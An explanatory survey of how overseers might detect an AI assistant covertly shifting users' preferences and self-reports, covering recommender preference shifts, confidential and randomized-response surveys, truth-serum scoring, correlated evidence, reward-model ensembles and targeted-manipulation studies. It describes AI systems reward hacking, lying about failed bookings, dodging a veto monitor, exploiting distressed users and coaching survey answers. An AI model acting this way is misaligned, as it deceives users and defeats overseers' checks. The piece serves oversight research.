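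Paul objects that Pettigrew's approach treats one's own future self like a third party. The selves may also score on different scales. If the new Marta says nine where the old one would have said seven, correcting her nine to seven gives staying a score of 7 − 3α. If her score for moving needs no correction, moving then scores higher at any positive weight α.

Pettigrew asks what a person should choose, whereas the overseers want to know what happened to Marta. Even if Brandt is right that past values have no claim on present choices, a sharp break with them may be evidence that something influenced her. The strength of that evidence depends on how much she would have changed anyway.

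### The change that would have happened anyway

Recommender systems choose which posts or videos people see. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, so a system that maximizes engagement over the long run has an incentive to move people towards the easier ones. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate these shifts.

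Their method starts with records of what a system offered each user and what the user picked. They train a model to infer the user's current preferences from these records and predict the next choice. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they have it make an offer, use the model to simulate the user's choice, add that choice to the history and repeat. This produces a simulated path of the user's preferences before anyone deploys the recommender.

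They then compare that path with changes they are willing to call safe. One candidate is no change at all, but people change their preferences all the time and a system that froze them would be undesirable. The other is "natural" change. Ideally, this would be the change in a user who could see all the content there is and had full control over how her own preferences developed. No such user exists, so Carroll and colleagues substitute one who receives random recommendations. Their measure of distance is

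D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

where xₜ is the item the user picks at time t, uₜ describes her preferences under the recommender, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ describes the preferences she would have had under safe change. D is large if she now enjoys things that she would otherwise have cared little for.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. They compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximizes immediate engagement, with a long-sighted one. They also trained a long-sighted version whose objective gave equal weight to engagement under current, initial and natural preferences. The table gives the total value of the items users picked, judged by each of these three sets of preferences.

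| Preferences used as the standard | Short-sighted | Long-sighted | Long-sighted, safe-change objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-sighted system does best when judged by users' preferences after it has changed them. The same items are worth roughly zero by the users' initial preferences and have negative value by their natural preferences. The version with the safe-change objective gets about 30% less engagement but does far better by initial and natural preferences, which is expected because Carroll and colleagues trained it on both.

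These figures depend on perfect knowledge of how the users' preferences change. When Carroll and colleagues used their learned model instead, the systems ranked in the same order, but the model overestimated the manipulative system's value by natural preferences, giving 2.05 when the true figure was −1.09. An overseer could have used the model to choose the less harmful system, but would have been wrong to conclude from it that the other did no harm.

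The simulation also can't show how often real recommenders behave like this. Carroll and colleagues made simulated users more predictable when they held certain preferences, so that the recommender would benefit from manipulating them. They also use "preferences" to mean tendencies that explain a user's next choice, which are different from a wish to live near one's sister. They acknowledge that their method is not well suited to long-term preferences.

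Later work makes the problem look harder. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight ways of defining alignment when preferences change and finds fault with all of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that aligning an AI with a person's preferences has a clear meaning once those preferences change. They would instead hold an assistant to the standards of its role, which the people affected should negotiate. Such a standard might forbid an assistant from spending a year reducing someone's ambitions unless she asked it to. The overseers could then judge the assistant's conduct without knowing how Marta would otherwise have turned out, but they still wouldn't know whether she is satisfied.

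### A baseline without AI

The comparison is fairly simple when a new assistant is the only one in town. The overseers give it to a random half of the volunteers and keep the rest, whom the AI leaves alone, as an untreated group. The comparison is much harder when everybody's employer, newspaper and friends use AI too.

Suppose, with invented figures, that people start at 70 on a 100-point scale of career ambition. After two years, those with the assistant are at 40 and those without it are at 50, so the assistant's measured effect is a fall of 10 points. But the people without it work for managers who take advice from an AI, and they spend their evenings with friends who want less because of the assistant. In a town without any AI, people might have been at 68, so AI in general would account for 28 of the 30 points that the assistant users lost. The 10-point difference can shrink towards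 zero as AI spreads, even if AI's total influence is growing.

Nobody can observe what the town would be like without AI. Data from before AI describe people who had other jobs and worries, and a random recommender is no substitute if AI systems wrote much of the material it draws from. It is also unclear whether the comparison should remove only Marta's assistant or all AI assistants. Removing only hers is easy to imagine, but if nobody had ever built one, she might have a different employer and a sister in a different city, and her values would have developed in response to them.

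Natural change isn't necessarily good, either. Left alone, Marta might have grown bitter about the bus line. Carroll and colleagues accept that their approach will penalize some harmless systems because it treats unfamiliar changes as suspect. That makes it reasonable for choosing which changes to investigate, but a poor test of whether someone is satisfied.

### Two routes to a quiet life

At thirty-five, Daniel, another invented case, was a barrister who worked every weekend and meant to become a judge. He wrote in his diary that he would rather fail than be comfortable. At forty-two, he handles wills and house sales in a small town, gets home by five and says he is content.

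In one version, he changed his mind through reflection. A friend's heart attack unsettled him, so he took three months off, was bored for the first month, and went back to work. He argued about it with his wife for a year and then turned down a promotion. In the other version, an assistant that maximized his wellbeing found that he rated his days higher when he worked less. It showed him articles about exhausted judges, praised his evenings at home and let invitations from senior colleagues sink to the bottom of his inbox, and he believes he worked it all out for himself.

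The diary and the present life are the same in both versions, so the consistency test gives the same result, which is that the younger Daniel would be appalled. Since his disapproval is equally likely on either route, it is no evidence of which one Daniel took, and it is only weak evidence about whether he is happy now. The overseers would learn more by asking what the younger Daniel would have thought of the route. He respected people who changed their minds after an argument, and he would have been furious about the inbox.

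Colburn's idea of covert influence also separates the two versions. The reflective Daniel explains his change by the heart attack and the arguments, as an outsider would. The other Daniel leaves out what the assistant did with his inbox. He can't tell the overseers about it, so they need logs of what the assistant showed and hid. The distinction would be less clear if the assistant had argued openly for a quiet life and Daniel had thought about its arguments for a year, much as he did with his wife's.

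A baseline would help only a little. Suppose that 15% of ambitious barristers give up their ambitions within seven years without the assistant, and 45% do so with it. If the assistant never preserves an ambition that someone would otherwise have given up, it causes two thirds of the changes among its users, but we can't tell from these figures whether Daniel's change is one of them.

The overseers could also tell him what the assistant did. If he shrugs, he may be at peace or merely passive. If he is furious but still doesn't want to go back to working weekends, they have better evidence that the quiet life suits him, because he has shown that he can still object.

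## Confidential reports

Daniel's reaction can help the overseers only if he lets them see it. He might be furious about the inbox and still shrug, because he feels foolish or fears they will take the assistant away. The overseers could have him answer anonymously on paper and promise that nobody who knows him will see the sheet.

Confidentiality can help people report what they believe about their lives when they would otherwise be afraid or unwilling to say it. If Marta thinks her life is a four but tells an interviewer it is a nine, she may write four on a private questionnaire. If she thinks it is a nine because the assistant spent a year persuading her, she will write nine in private too. Confidentiality therefore protects against some ways the assistant could change what people report, but it doesn't stop the assistant from changing what they believe.

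### Answers without a listener

People describe their lives less favourably when no interviewer is listening. Pew Research Center's *From Telephone to the Web* (2015) randomly assigned 3,003 American adults to answer 60 questions either by phone with an interviewer or alone on the web. By phone, 62% said they were very satisfied with their family life, compared with 44% on the web. For social life, the figures were 43% and 29%. These gaps were among the largest in the study, where the median was five percentage points. People on the web were also more likely to say they had been unable to afford food or medical care in the past year.

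The gap between phone and web answers about social life was smallest among people who called themselves very happy, as expected if they had less to hide. People also softened their criticism when speaking to an interviewer. Among Republicans and people leaning Republican, 53% rated Hillary Clinton very unfavourably on the web, but only 36% did so by phone. However, answers about general happiness were the same in both modes, so an interviewer doesn't distort every answer. The web respondents also belonged to a standing panel and were not anonymous to Pew, so the experiment shows the effect of removing the interviewer, which is only part of confidentiality.

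Other surveys mostly show the same pattern. Blanchflower, Bryson and Cui (2025), in *An Evaluation of Biases in Wellbeing Estimates*, found that in a study of 22 countries, telephone interviews tended to produce higher wellbeing scores than online answers. *Health monitoring at the Robert Koch Institute* compares two German surveys that ran in parallel. Symptoms of depression and anxiety were more common in the survey people filled in themselves than in the telephone survey. According to *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic*, the share of people who called themselves happy or very happy fell by six percentage points when a Dutch survey replaced personal interviews with a paper questionnaire in 2004.

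In Flanders, average life satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 in face-to-face surveys from 2008 to 2018, and 7.3 after the statistics office switched to self-completion in 2021. *Modes and Measurement of Subjective Well-Being in Flanders* (Verlet and Callens, 2025) leaves open whether wellbeing really fell, which is sensible because the switch came during a pandemic. The OECD's guide for national statistics offices, *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), concludes that web answers are consistently lower than answers by phone or in person, though the difference may be small or statistically insignificant.

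A small average difference can hide large individual ones. If one person in twenty drops from nine to three when answering in private, and the rest don't change their answers, the average falls by only 0.3. Overseers looking for hidden misery should therefore check the lowest private answers as well as the average.

### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification in 1987 for misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. It goes further than keeping quiet, because the person expresses a preference she doesn't have. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Kuran argued that people weigh the social rewards of conforming against the discomfort of hiding their views, and that each person has a threshold at which she switches from conforming to speaking out. A policy that most people privately dislike can therefore have overwhelming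 public support. His main example is communist Eastern Europe, where millions of dissatisfied citizens publicly backed their governments. When a few people speak out, others with slightly higher thresholds join them, and support can collapse with little warning.

Something similar could happen in Marta's town. If everybody seems delighted with the assistants, a person with doubts may praise hers too, which makes the next doubter feel even more alone. Kuran considers the secret ballot a partial remedy for this, and a confidential survey could help in the same way. It might show that a third of the town has doubts, and publishing that figure would make it easier for those people to speak.

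But Kuran also describes a later stage at which a secret ballot no longer helps. People who hide their objections also stop mentioning the facts behind them, so younger people grow up hearing neither and come to support the existing arrangements sincerely. A secret vote would then show real support, but only because earlier pressure had kept the alternatives out of view.

Kuran thinks this is less likely where people learn mainly from personal experience. That seems reassuring in Marta's case, because she can tell from her own experience that her job is dull. However, the assistant has spent a year discussing that experience with her, including what to compare it with and how much it matters. It may have brought about in one year a change that Kuran expected to take a generation across a society.

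### Protecting an answer with a coin

Some people won't trust a promise of confidentiality. Randomized response, which S. L. Warner proposed in 1965, protects them even if someone reads their answers. In a later version with forced answers, each person flips a coin in private. On heads she says "dissatisfied" whatever she thinks, and on tails she answers truthfully. Nobody else can tell whether a particular "dissatisfied" was a forced answer.

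The overseers can still work out the total. About half of the people get heads, so

share saying "dissatisfied" = ½ + ½ × share who are dissatisfied

and therefore

share who are dissatisfied = 2 × share saying "dissatisfied" − 1.

If 30 out of 100 people are dissatisfied, 50 people answer "dissatisfied" because of the coin, and 15 of the 50 who answer truthfully do too. The total is 65%, from which the formula gives the true rate of 30%.

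With 1,000 people, the method's typical chance error is about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. Each answer is also weak evidence about the person who gave it. If Marta says "dissatisfied", the chance that she is dissatisfied rises only from 30% to 46%.

Now suppose that the AI convinces people that their lives are fine. By the standard the overseers have chosen, 30 of the 100 are still dissatisfied, but only 10 think they are. The coin still produces 50 "dissatisfied" answers, and the truthful half adds 5. The total is 55%, so the formula gives 10%, which is 20 points too low even though everyone followed the rules.

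An AI could also get this result by leading people to break the rules. It might remark that saying "dissatisfied" when you are satisfied is a lie, whatever the coin shows. If a fifth of the people who get heads then say "satisfied", the total is again 55%.

| Out of 100 people | At the start | The AI changes beliefs | The AI undermines the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied | 30 | 30 | 30 |
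| Believe they are dissatisfied | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Say "dissatisfied" after heads | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Say "dissatisfied" after tails | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Say "dissatisfied" in total | 65 | 55 | 55 |
| Estimate from the formula | 30% | 10% | 10% |

The overseers could detect the interference by adding a question whose true answer they know and checking whether the formula recovers that answer. This check would not reveal whether the AI had changed people's beliefs about their lives.

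### Harms that people notice

The best evidence on how people rate an AI that has misled them comes from conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million of these conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions conflict with her values.

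A transcript seldom reveals what someone values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for these harms. For example, the AI might confirm a delusion, pass moral judgment on a user's partner, or write every message a user sends in a courtship. A language model graded each conversation from "none" to "severe" on each kind of harm, and no researcher read users' conversations. Its grades were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. This test is lenient because the scale has only four levels, so a grader who always answered "mild" would be off by more than one level only on the severe cases.

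Severe potential for harm was rare, at about 1 conversation in 1,300 for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. Users themselves usually asked for the verdicts and scripts, and seldom pushed back.

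Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In about 1 conversation in 2,100, a user appeared to have adopted a false belief or acted on one. Some came to believe in elaborate conspiracies against them and ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Most still expressed the belief rather than regret. In about 1 conversation in 5,600, a user had acted against their own values or judgment, typically by sending a partner or relative a message that the AI had drafted. Many regretted it immediately, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

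To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers examined more than 500,000 others that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a larger share of thumbs up than the average rated conversation, as did those in which users had adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average for conversations in which users had made judgments or taken actions that conflicted with their own values.

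Part of this contrast follows from how Sharma and colleagues identified the cases. They often recognized an action as contrary to a user's values because the user expressed regret, and people who regret an action seldom give a thumbs up. They recognized an adopted belief partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which are already close to a favourable rating. Someone who sent the drafted message without ever noticing that it was unlike her would be missing from the regretful group. The researchers think their rates of actual harm are probably too low, because people may not notice a harm or may not return to the conversation to complain.

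The ratings also differ from confidential reports about a person's life. A thumbs up sends Anthropic the whole conversation, though anonymously, and applies only to that conversation. Nobody asked these users months later how things had turned out, and people who rate conversations may be unlike those who don't. Rated conversations with potential for harm became more common over the year, and Sharma and colleagues can't tell how much of the rise came from changes in the AI, its users or the people who chose to leave ratings.

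Even so, the study shows that people can adopt false beliefs from an AI and sincerely approve of the conversation that led to them. Sincere reports reveal the harms that people notice. Someone who sends a cruel message may get an angry reply within the hour, giving her a reason to reconsider, but she may never encounter anything that contradicts a mistaken belief about her neighbours. If Marta's assistant had drafted a letter resigning from the orchestra and she had regretted sending it, a confidential report would be a good way to find out. Gradually losing interest in moving house gives her no similar moment of regret.

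### One question or many

A confidential survey could ask Marta about parts of her life as well as the whole, and the answers may differ. In *Concordance Between Life Satisfaction and Six Elements of Well-Being*, Pronk, Kottke and colleagues (2016) analysed answers from 23,268 employees of six companies belonging to a health care provider in Minnesota. The employees rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and answered questions about six areas, including their careers, finances and social lives. Pronk and colleagues counted an employee's overall wellbeing as high if at least five of the six areas scored nine or ten.

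Of the people with high overall wellbeing, 83% rated their life satisfaction at nine or ten, compared with 28% of everyone else. A nine or ten therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.9 for high wellbeing by this standard. Because few people met the standard, only 35% of those who gave a nine or ten had high overall wellbeing. Pronk and colleagues suggest that the other 65% had adapted to unfavourable circumstances, or that their satisfaction came from something outside the six areas. Their data don't show which explanation is right, and either could apply to Marta.

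The separate questions would still be useful if the assistant had taught her to mind the job less without changing her opinion of it. She might then rate her life a nine and her career a three, and the overseers would know what to ask about next. But an assistant that knew the questions could try to influence her answer to each one.

### What an AI can learn from a secret survey

Confidentiality hides an answer only from anyone who doesn't already know it. After a year of daily conversations with Marta, the assistant can probably predict her answer, and it can use its predictions to choose whom to try to influence without seeing anyone's answers.

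Published totals can show the AI which methods raise reported satisfaction. Suppose it praises quiet evenings in one district and dwells on other people's misfortunes in another, and each district has 10,000 respondents. If the survey then finds 70% satisfied in one and 66% in the other, the AI can use the more successful approach next year. Randomized response wouldn't prevent this, because with so many people the coin flips add only about one percentage point of error to each total. The overseers could hide the totals from the AI, but if its makers keep whichever version gets the best total, they will still select for successful persuasion.

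In a small group, a total can also reveal an individual's answer. If Marta's firm reports that 12 of its 40 employees are dissatisfied, and 39 of the 40 have told their assistants what they answered, subtraction gives the fortieth answer. Randomized response does help here, because the coin flips hide each person's view.

Respondents also have to believe that their answers are confidential. An assistant could weaken that belief just by mentioning that it can usually guess what people put. Even someone who trusts the survey may care what the overseers do with the results. Marta may have grown attached to her assistant, as people did to a friendly chatbot in the study by Kirk and colleagues. If she thinks a poor result would lead the overseers to withdraw the assistant, she has a reason to write nine even if her answer stays secret.

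### Paying people to be sincere

Economists have tried to give people a positive reason to answer truthfully. The simplest scheme pays people when their answers match, but this encourages them to guess what most others will say. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) gives the example of someone labelling a picture of an Iberian lynx. If she doubts that others will recognize the species, she does better to write "lynx". By the same logic, a dissatisfied person in a town where most people are satisfied would write "satisfied".

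Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a scheme that removes this advantage of the majority answer. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer it. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Its score is

log (actual share of people giving the answer / average predicted share)

and people earn further points for accurate predictions. In an example from *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013), an answer that 50% of people give scores well if they predicted 25%, and badly if they predicted 75%.

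The scheme relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Suppose dissatisfied people predict that 40% of the town is dissatisfied, satisfied people predict 20%, and everyone knows this. A dissatisfied person expects 40% of the answers to be "dissatisfied" but the average prediction to be only 28% (0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 20%), so she expects "dissatisfied" to score well. A satisfied person expects 80% of the answers to be "satisfied" and the average prediction to be 76%, so he expects to do best with "satisfied". (Prelec's formula uses a geometric average, which changes these figures slightly but leads to the same choices.) Each does best by telling the truth, provided that the others do.

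The scheme rewards people for answering sincerely, even if they are wrong about themselves. It compares their answers with their predictions of one another's answers, and never with how their lives are going. If the assistant has convinced people that they are satisfied, they will sincerely say so and expect that answer to score best.

An AI could also weaken the incentive to answer honestly. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describes two conditions, both from Prelec's original paper, under which the advantage of honesty shrinks towards zero. One is that people already know how common each answer is. If the assistant convinces everybody that 90% of the town is satisfied, they will all predict 90%. If 90% then say they are satisfied, both answers are exactly as common as predicted, and both score zero. The other condition is that people give the same answer for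 different reasons, which may well be true of "satisfied" in a town where some people have good lives and others are in a state of induced inertia.

Experiments give the scheme some support. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, researchers asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognized, after inventing a third of the items. Claims to recognize invented items scored badly, and paying people by their scores made their answers more truthful. Pickard's *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* reports that the scheme measurably improved honesty in online surveys where the researchers knew roughly what honest answers would look like in aggregate. In both cases the researchers had something to check the answers against, but Marta's overseers do not.

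Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes of this general kind and concluded that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend them yet. The schemes assume that people don't care what happens to the information they provide, but people who are fond of their assistant may care. People can also collude to raise their rewards, and an assistant that advises the whole town could coordinate them. Lehmann's main criticism is that most of the schemes are too complicated for respondents to understand, so the incentives have little effect. Respondents who don't understand the scoring might well ask their assistant how to answer.

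## Whether several signals together are harder to shape

Even if an assistant has coached Marta's survey answers, the overseers could also check her sister's account, her diary and her old letters, and trust the signs of satisfaction only in people who do well on all four. If each signal goes wrong for different reasons, they will rarely all be wrong at once. Faking four signals also takes more effort than faking one, because the fakes have to be consistent with each other. For example, if Marta's sister says that Marta never goes out, a full diary would contradict her.

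The argument that several signals take more effort to shape is strongest when the AI changes the report, because it has to falsify each record separately. If the AI changes the person instead, as Marta's assistant did, most of the signals shift at once.

### Four signals from a 50% prior

Suppose that half of 1,000 people are satisfied and that each of four signals, like the survey in the earlier example, is positive for 80% of satisfied people and 30% of the others. If the signals err independently, all four are positive for 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the satisfied people and 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, of the rest. That makes 205 satisfied people and 4 others, so someone with four positive signals has a 98% chance of being satisfied.

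Now suppose that for one unsatisfied person in five, the AI makes every signal positive. These 100 people join the 205, along with about 3 others who get four positives by chance, and the figure falls to 66%. With eight signals it is 46%, lower than the 50% the overseers started with, so unanimous positives are now evidence against satisfaction. Each added signal gives satisfied people another chance of a negative result, so only 84 of them get eight positives, but all 100 people whose signals the AI shaped still do.

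| Signals, all positive | Errors are independent | AI fakes every signal for 1 unsatisfied person in 5 | AI fakes every signal for 1 person in 5, satisfied or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 65% | 66% |
| 2 | 88% | 70% | 72% |
| 4 | 98% | 66% | 72% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 46% | 63% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 12% | 53% |

The third column assumes that the AI leaves satisfied people's signals alone, as it might if it shapes signals only for people whose scores are low. The last column drops this assumption. A perfect record then mostly shows that the AI has shaped the signals, which is equally likely for both groups, so the figure falls towards 50% but never below it.

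In the third column's case, one negative signal is better evidence of satisfaction than none. Someone with three positive signals out of four has an 87% chance of being satisfied, against 66% for someone with four, because this AI leaves no negatives when it interferes. The overseers could also detect the interference from the totals. With eight signals, satisfied people should get exactly seven positives twice as often as eight, but the overseers would find about 168 people with seven and 184 with eight.

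An AI that expected the results to be counted would leave a few of them negative. If it exactly copied the pattern of results among satisfied people, there would be 100 unsatisfied people who looked the same for every 500 satisfied ones. However many signals were combined, the chance that a person with those results was satisfied could not exceed 500 in 600, or 83%.

### Evidence that is too good to be true

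Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, worked out when unanimous evidence stops being convincing. Their first example is a Roman pot dug up in Britain. To find out whether it was made there, archaeologists test it for a trace element found in British clay. The test is wrong 30% of the time, so they repeat it. But 1% of pots come from makers who added the element, and those pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. Confidence that the pot is British peaks after five straight positives. Further positives make it more likely that the pot is one of the 1%, and confidence falls back towards 50%.

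Gunn and colleagues then apply the same reasoning to police line-ups. In an experiment they cite, witnesses identified the culprit 52% of the time, and they estimate that witnesses would pick an innocent suspect 13% of the time. Suppose one line-up in a hundred is so badly run that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty. If the suspect initially has a 50% chance of being guilty, no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95% certainty. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten witnesses who agree are weaker evidence than three. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judea, acquitted any defendant whom all its judges found guilty. It had 23 judges for ordinary capital cases, and in the line-up model, guilt is barely more likely than not when 23 witnesses are unanimous.

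Confidence doesn't always return to its starting point. If 80% of the odd pots were British, it would settle at 80%. In Marta's town, confidence keeps falling because the coached people are all unsatisfied.

Adding witnesses doesn't make a biased line-up any less biased, but an AI may find eight signals harder to fake than four. Even so, the extra signals may not help the overseers. If doubling the number of signals halved the share of unsatisfied people whom the AI could fully coach, from 20% to 10%, eight positives would mean a 63% chance of satisfaction, slightly below the 66% for four. The share would have to fall to about 8% before eight positives became stronger evidence than four.

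### When varied evidence confirms more

Philosophers of science have long discussed the thesis that varied evidence supports a hypothesis better than more evidence of the same kind. Claveau and Grenier recount that some scholars claimed to have proved it formally before others found counterexamples. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) describe cases in which positive results from one instrument confirm a hypothesis more than positive results from several independent instruments.

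For example, suppose each source has a 20% chance of being reliable, in which case it is always right. Otherwise it gives random results, a quarter of them positive, whatever the truth. Two positives then have a likelihood ratio of 5 if they come from the same source, but only 4 if they come from separate sources. An unreliable source would seldom produce two positives in a row, so the second one is also evidence that the source is reliable.

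Claveau (2013) objected that an unreliable source may be systematically biased instead of random. Suppose that each unreliable source in the example always repeats one answer, which is "positive" for a quarter of them. The likelihood ratio for two positives from one source then drops to 2, because the second positive adds nothing. For two separate sources it is still 4, so the more varied evidence is stronger.

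This suits Marta's case better, because an assistant that has coached one of her answers will probably coach the next in the same direction. But two sources are "separate" only if their biases are unrelated. If a single AI biases both, the ratio is 2 again, and surveying Marta and asking her sister is no more informative than surveying Marta twice.

Claveau also found that when independence is treated as a matter of degree, more independence doesn't always strengthen confirmation. Claveau and Grenier later showed that the thesis can fail whatever the probability that the sources are unreliable, and call it at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) again finds exceptions in a model where unreliable instruments still provide some information. The overseers therefore need to know whether one intervention could move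 all the signals, because they can't judge the set by how different the signals look.

### Panels of judges that share mistakes

AI developers have tested a version of this on their own products. They often train a chatbot to score well on a reward model, a second AI that has learned from people's choices to predict which answers people will prefer. The chatbot can earn high scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, so an obvious defence is to combine the scores of several reward models.

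Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, built such panels at Google. They took five language models that differed only in the random seed used for pretraining, the first stage of learning from general text. They trained five reward models from each, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 per task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed much more about the answers of a chatbot trained against one of them, especially if their pretraining seeds differed.

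Eisenstein and colleagues first had the reward models choose the best of many draft summaries. A larger reward model then compared each choice with an ordinary draft. It preferred the choice of a single reward model 85.3% of the time, that of a panel of five models with shared pretraining 87.3% of the time, and that of a panel of five with separate pretraining 90% of the time. The larger model was trained on the same human ratings, so it might share the panel's mistakes, but a different AI judge also preferred the panels' choices to those of single models.

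The panels did not stop the exploitation. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained chatbots against a panel, about half of the answers were lists, compared with 8% in the data the reward models had learned from. In one task, summaries doubled in length. In another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. All the reward models in each panel scored these changes highly, so averaging their scores didn't help. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that scores within such panels tend to differ on borderline cases of a familiar kind. Training can lead a chatbot to give unfamiliar kinds of answers, which all the reward models misjudge in the same way.

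Later studies measured how much independence a panel has. In Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people to check against. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would have produced less than one such case. Kohli converts the average correlation r between the errors of k judges into a number of independent votes:

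effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel's overall accuracy was 72%, so unanimity was still a good sign, though nobody was trying to fool these judges.

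Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found that four reward models were worth about 1.5. They also had a panel of five choose among a weak model's 32 answers to each of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The panel picked a correct answer 10% of the time, about 3 percentage points more often than its members did on average. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat a plain average.

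Their main result is a proof that judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Each score is the true quality plus an error. If Marta's four signals are all nine, her true level may be nine, with every signal correct, or four, with every signal five points too high. Both cases produce the same scores, with no disagreement between them. To tell the cases apart, overseers need evidence from outside the panel or a further assumption about the errors.

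In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) rewarded a model for mathematics solutions that an AI evaluator considered correct, without checking the answers. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with further training it fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four evaluators made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found phrases that most of them endorsed.

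### Singling out the vulnerable

These experiments treat every user alike, but an AI can treat users differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users, played by other language models. In one setting, users talked to it as they would to a therapist. Some were open to manipulation and gave a thumbs up if the chatbot encouraged a harmful wish, such as taking drugs, while the rest preferred sound advice. Even when this group made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful wishes and gave everyone else sensible answers.

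Such behaviour barely shows in an average. This chatbot scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, which contain no such users. Adding conventional safety data to the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm.

Williams and colleagues also let a second AI veto conversations it considered harmful, removing them before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, though none of the four versions they tried worked best in every case. In another setting, users asked the chatbot to book travel, and the booking tool failed. Without the veto, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. With the veto, the chatbot lied less because the second AI caught the lies, but it began to talk people out of travelling, which the second AI often missed. For example, the chatbot asked users whether they really wanted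 to visit New York in such weather.

When Williams and colleagues had the chatbot reason in writing before it answered, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. Such reasoning may not reveal what drives a model's behaviour, but it would reassure an overseer who read it to check the chatbot's motives.

The users were simulated and the conversations lasted one or two exchanges, so the study shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it does. Sharma and colleagues later studied real use of Claude and found that users rate some potentially harmful conversations highly. They also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On invented prompts, it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users and the reward model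 might therefore both rate the same bad conversation highly.

Current models can also target a weakness when someone gives them a reason to. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) set up customer-service chats in which the business secretly told the assistant to promote the option it would not have recommended on its own. Of 15 models, 14 promoted that option, and 12 used a customer's distress or money trouble to do so. In one case, an assistant told a customer that being short of money was a reason to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. The remaining model, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the secret option in at most about 2% of replies.

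Jiang and colleagues changed one sentence of the customer's message to isolate the effect of disclosing a weakness. In nine open models given a plain instruction, distress raised the rate of exploitation by 6.7 percentage points more than calm did, and money trouble raised it by 10.4 points more than having enough money did. Admitting ignorance made exploitation slightly less common. These assistants were following an instruction, whereas the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' study had learned whom to target through training.

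An AI judge that reads the conversation provides some protection. Purpose-trained detectors distinguished exploitative sales talk from ordinary sales talk with 79% accuracy, while general-purpose AI judges averaged 62% at best. But the detectors did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training, and an assistant like Marta's could find one that nobody had thought to include.

### Disagreement as an alarm

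Several signals together can also reveal tampering that has only partly worked. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) gives the example of a diamond in a vault with two cameras. If a thief doctors only one camera, one picture shows the diamond and the other an empty shelf. If an honest guard fails to protect the diamond, both pictures show an empty shelf. Similarly, if the assistant tries to improve Marta's life and fails, all her signals should stay low. If it has coached her survey answers but not yet reached her sister, only the survey will improve.

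Jiang and colleagues describe research in which AI advisers with a hidden objective raised people's odds of choosing the worse of two options fivefold to eightfold, but people still rated the advisers as helpful. Someone who saw the choices as well as the ratings would have had a reason to investigate, which the ratings alone would not have given them.

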